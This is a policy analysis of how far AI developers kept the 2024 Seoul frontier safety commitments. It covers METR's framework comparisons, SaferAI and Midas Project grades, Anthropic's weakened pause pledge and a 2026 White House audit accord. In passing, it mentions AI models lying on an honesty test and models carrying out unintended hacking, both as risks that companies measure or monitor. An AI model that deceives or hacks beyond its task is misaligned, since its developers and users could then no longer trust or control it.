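Naver has a reasonable defence on misuse. It sorts AI systems in a matrix by their use and their need for safeguards, and says that some special-purpose systems should not be deployed. This limit depends on the setting in which a system runs, though Naver describes such cases as theoretical. Its policy on loss of control is weaker, because a sixfold rise in performance only triggers another test. Naver still needs to say what test result would be unacceptable.

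NVIDIA gives each model a risk score linked to the greatest harm it would permit. A model that scores 5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, and one that scores 4 needs approval from the head of a business unit. The scores are a kind of risk threshold and can be checked, but they mainly determine who must approve a model. Paragraph II calls for companies to state the point at which the risk would be too high for anyone to approve.

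Cohere has the weakest case of the three. Its Chief Scientist decides whether a product is safe based on "multi-faceted evaluations and testing", and METR quotes no limit that would constrain that decision. Unless METR overlooked one, Cohere has not done what paragraph II requires.

METR applies its category of capability thresholds somewhat loosely. It credits xAI with such thresholds, but the two figures it quotes from xAI's August framework measure how well a model's safeguards work and how it behaves, not what it is able to do. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it lies less than half the time, a lenient limit, on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Both kinds of threshold are acceptable under the Seoul text, but if METR counts them as capability thresholds, its reason for excluding Naver's matrix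 is less clear.

Paragraph IV leaves less room for interpretation. It covers both development and deployment, so a framework that fully reflects it needs conditions for halting each. METR finds both in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Microsoft's is the plainest, saying the company will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

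Five companies have only one of the two. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions for withholding a model from use but not for stopping its development, so their conditions don't cover the danger that someone steals a model before release. Magic and NVIDIA have only conditions for stopping development. METR's decision not to credit Magic with deployment conditions is debatable, because METR wrote in August 2024 that Magic had committed not to deploy advanced coding models before testing them for dangerous capabilities and putting mitigations in place. Cohere has neither kind of condition.

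All six companies with both conditions are among the original sixteen signatories. The other ten have published either no framework that METR counts or one in which METR found at most half of what paragraph IV requires.

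## Whether a published framework fulfils the promise

METR's list shows which companies published a framework, and the dates show which did so by the Paris deadline. They don't show whether a company demonstrated how it meets the eight paragraphs of the Seoul text, or whether it then followed its framework. A company can also rewrite its framework to promise less and stay on the list. The Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have each tried to judge the frameworks' contents, and all three were less satisfied than a count of twelve frameworks would suggest.

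### Two attempts to mark the frameworks

The Midas Project launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker as the Paris summit opened. It graded the sixteen original signatories on their written policies and, where it had evidence, on their actions. According to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, Anthropic's B- was the highest grade and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil some component of the promise.

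This seems to contradict METR, which counts frameworks from ten of the same sixteen companies. ITU's breakdown of the tracker can reconcile the two. It says six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Ten companies had therefore complied at least partly, the same number of original signatories that METR lists with a framework. The six that fell short are probably the six that METR leaves out, including IBM and Samsung, whose documents it does not count. This match is an inference, because the press release names only Mistral, Meta and xAI among the ten that did not fully meet the commitments. If it holds, the Midas Project and METR agree about which companies published frameworks. They differ over companies such as Meta, whose published framework the Midas Project found incomplete.

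A company could apparently be graded "fully met" for addressing every component, even if it did some of them badly. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds, the subject of paragraph II, at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The tracker's author called it an opinionated take and told readers not to take the grades too seriously.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

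In the latest version of the study, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. A typical company could therefore improve a great deal by copying its rivals. For analysing and evaluating risks, the same calculation gives only 39%, which suggests that even the best existing practices in this area are weak.

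The table sets these scores beside the number of METR's nine elements that each framework contained in December 2025.

| Company | Elements present, of nine | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
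| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The two measures put the companies in much the same order, which is some reason to trust both. But companies with all nine elements score anywhere from 18% to 34%. Microsoft has all nine and scores only 7% for identifying risks.

The scores are low partly because the standard is high. SaferAI's researchers call their criteria aspirational and acknowledge that other industries have had decades to develop such practices. They also scored only the frameworks, so a careful company that writes little may score lower than a careless one that writes a lot. They cite xAI as a company that did not follow its own framework. It had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, so SaferAI had an interest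 in that result.

A high score also does not mean that a company has set its limits in the right place. SaferAI's researchers point out that a company could earn credit for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Reading the frameworks is not enough to tell whether a threshold is too high, because that is a question about risk.

### When a company rewrites its framework

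The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and some have since removed limits from their frameworks.

xAI's February 2025 draft contained placeholder thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to SaferAI's researchers, and in August xAI published a final framework without them. A placeholder is not a firm promise, but a threshold that vanishes a month after a model passes it offers no protection.

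Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, issued in February 2026, is a more important case because Anthropic had made one of the clearest promises to stop. Version 2.2, of May 2025, required Anthropic to put specified safeguards in place once a model crossed a capability threshold. If it could not, and no interim measure was good enough, it would take the model out of use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any comparable or more capable model until its security was adequate. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic openly acknowledged the danger and pressed the American government to regulate.

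In version 3.0 Anthropic moved this concern about competitors from the footnote to the centre of the policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone whenever its safeguards fall short. Its commitment to delay a model applies mainly when it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, Anthropic promises regular reports on the risks of its models, a public roadmap of safety goals and outside review of some of the reports.

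Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also argues that evaluations have been less conclusive than it hoped, that governments have been slow to act, and that a single company cannot achieve some of the strongest protections without governments' help.

The argument about competitors is serious, and METR's forerunner ARC Evals accepted a version of it in 2023. But the signatories knew in May 2024 that they were competing with one another, and they put no exception for competition into paragraph IV. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage, and if every company waits for the others, none will stop. Developers' recent calls for a slowdown have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) observes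 that the pauses endorsed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on verifiable terms.

Anthropic clearly met the procedural requirement of the Seoul commitments, since it published the new policy and its reasons. Whether the revision breaks the commitments in substance depends on how one reads the clause on evolving approaches. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the companies say that their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to meeting the three outcomes may evolve. This could mean that the paragraphs are themselves the approaches, so a company may drop even the promise to stop if it explains why. It could also mean that the outcomes are fixed, so Anthropic may change how it manages its risks but must still manage them effectively.

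The permissive reading fits the wording better, but under it paragraph IV would require almost nothing. On the stricter reading, Anthropic would have to show that reports and a roadmap control the danger about as well as a pause would, which it has not done. On balance, Anthropic used the clause as written, and its policy no longer contains the unconditional promise it made in paragraph IV. METR issued its latest comparison two months before the change, so its tables still list Anthropic's older halting conditions.

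The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing what competitors might do. Seven experts graded companies for the institute in summer 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and said the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". They urged Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0, and OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the internal safety group.

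Some frameworks included conditions from the start that let the company do less than it had promised. In the version it published days before the Paris summit, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Both documents count as published by the deadline, but each left the company free to decide later how much of the promise to keep.

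The institute's grades for safety frameworks also show that a published framework can be worth little. Anthropic received a B-, the best of the nine companies, despite the criticism of its new policy. xAI has published a framework and received a D. Z.ai, the Seoul signatory formerly called Zhipu AI, has not published one and received a D-, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. Mistral received an F, and the reviewers told it to publish a full framework. At least Z.ai, then, had still not met its commitment in mid-2026, more than a year after the Paris deadline. DeepSeek received an F and Alibaba a D-, but neither company signed the Seoul commitments, so their grades have no bearing on whether the signatories kept their word.

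### Review at the summits

The Paris summit was the deadline for the promise and the obvious occasion to check it. In their joint statement there, governments noted the voluntary commitments launched at the earlier summits but did not say which companies had kept them. No official company-by-company review is known from Paris or from the February 2026 summit in India, and outsiders did that work instead.

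There is a good case for making such a review a regular item. Jimmy Pham, a programme manager at the Midas Project, argued in the release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy that governments and civil society have a "critical role" and must ensure that companies do not benefit from the reputation that safety promises bring while failing to keep them. The British and South Korean governments had given the signatories much of their publicity, and a list of defaulters at the next summit would have taken them little effort. ITU notes that the summits have become a more structured series and reports recommendations to institutionalise them further, for sustained impact. A standing review would be one way to do that, since each host could otherwise set a new agenda.

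One objection is that the companies made their promises voluntarily and did not agree to be inspected. The Seoul text does not provide for inspection, and companies might promise less next time if they expected to be judged publicly. President Trump has been the most prominent defender of leaving the companies to themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and said that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That complexity may make it hard for outsiders to test a model, but they can still check whether a company such as Mistral has published a safety framework.

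The objection about secrecy is stronger when the review goes beyond the published text. Paragraph VII already lets companies keep sensitive details from the public, and a government might learn more from a confidential conversation than from a public hearing. The American government has moved partly in this direction with a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, policy advocates objected to the confidentiality and asked Trump to release that framework. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government can examine sensitive evidence in private and still announce which companies it examined, against what standard, and with what result.

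Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball. On that view, another round of voluntary review would be a poor substitute for law. However, the laws in California and the EU do not cover every signatory or require every company to publish its full framework, and Duball writes that Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes federal legislation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the Future of Life Institute's findings that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

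A summit review therefore seems worth having, if only to list publicly which companies have published frameworks, what has changed and which paragraphs remain unaddressed. Governments could do this from public documents, but could not learn from them whether a company had followed its own rules.

### Auditors and compliance reviews

Somebody has to look inside a company to find out whether it followed its framework. In a compliance review, an outside reviewer compares what the company did with what its framework required. The reviewer might check whether the company ran its evaluations on time, whether the right people approved a release, and whether the promised security controls were in operation. Such a review can show that a company broke its promise, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

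SaferAI's researchers argue for independent audits, saying that outsiders otherwise cannot tell a company with good practices and a thin document from one with poor practices and a detailed document. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits but finds that companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". Its reviewers asked Google DeepMind and Meta to establish audits of their own.

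In September 2026 the White House obtained a broader promise. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities bears the signatures of Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and for unintended hacking by the models themselves.
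2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

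The accord originally had no timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to one with the administration's AI task force in early December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to have completed a first review by the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract, much as some signatories met the Paris deadline by posting a document.

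Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and state what they did not examine, and she questions the objectivity of a firm that audits controls it helped to design. Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind, so she has an interest in accreditation rules that would favour established auditors. Her point still holds, and it applies to the small field of AI safety too. METR commented on a draft of Amazon's framework and SaferAI helped with G42's, so by her standard each would have to disclose that work before reviewing the company.

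These audits would not necessarily test the Seoul commitments either. The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An audit could find that every control works even though the company has dropped its promise to pause. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, which does not by itself make them public.

All six companies in the accord signed the Seoul commitments and already have frameworks on METR's list. The other fourteen Seoul signatories, including all those that never published a framework, are not in the accord.
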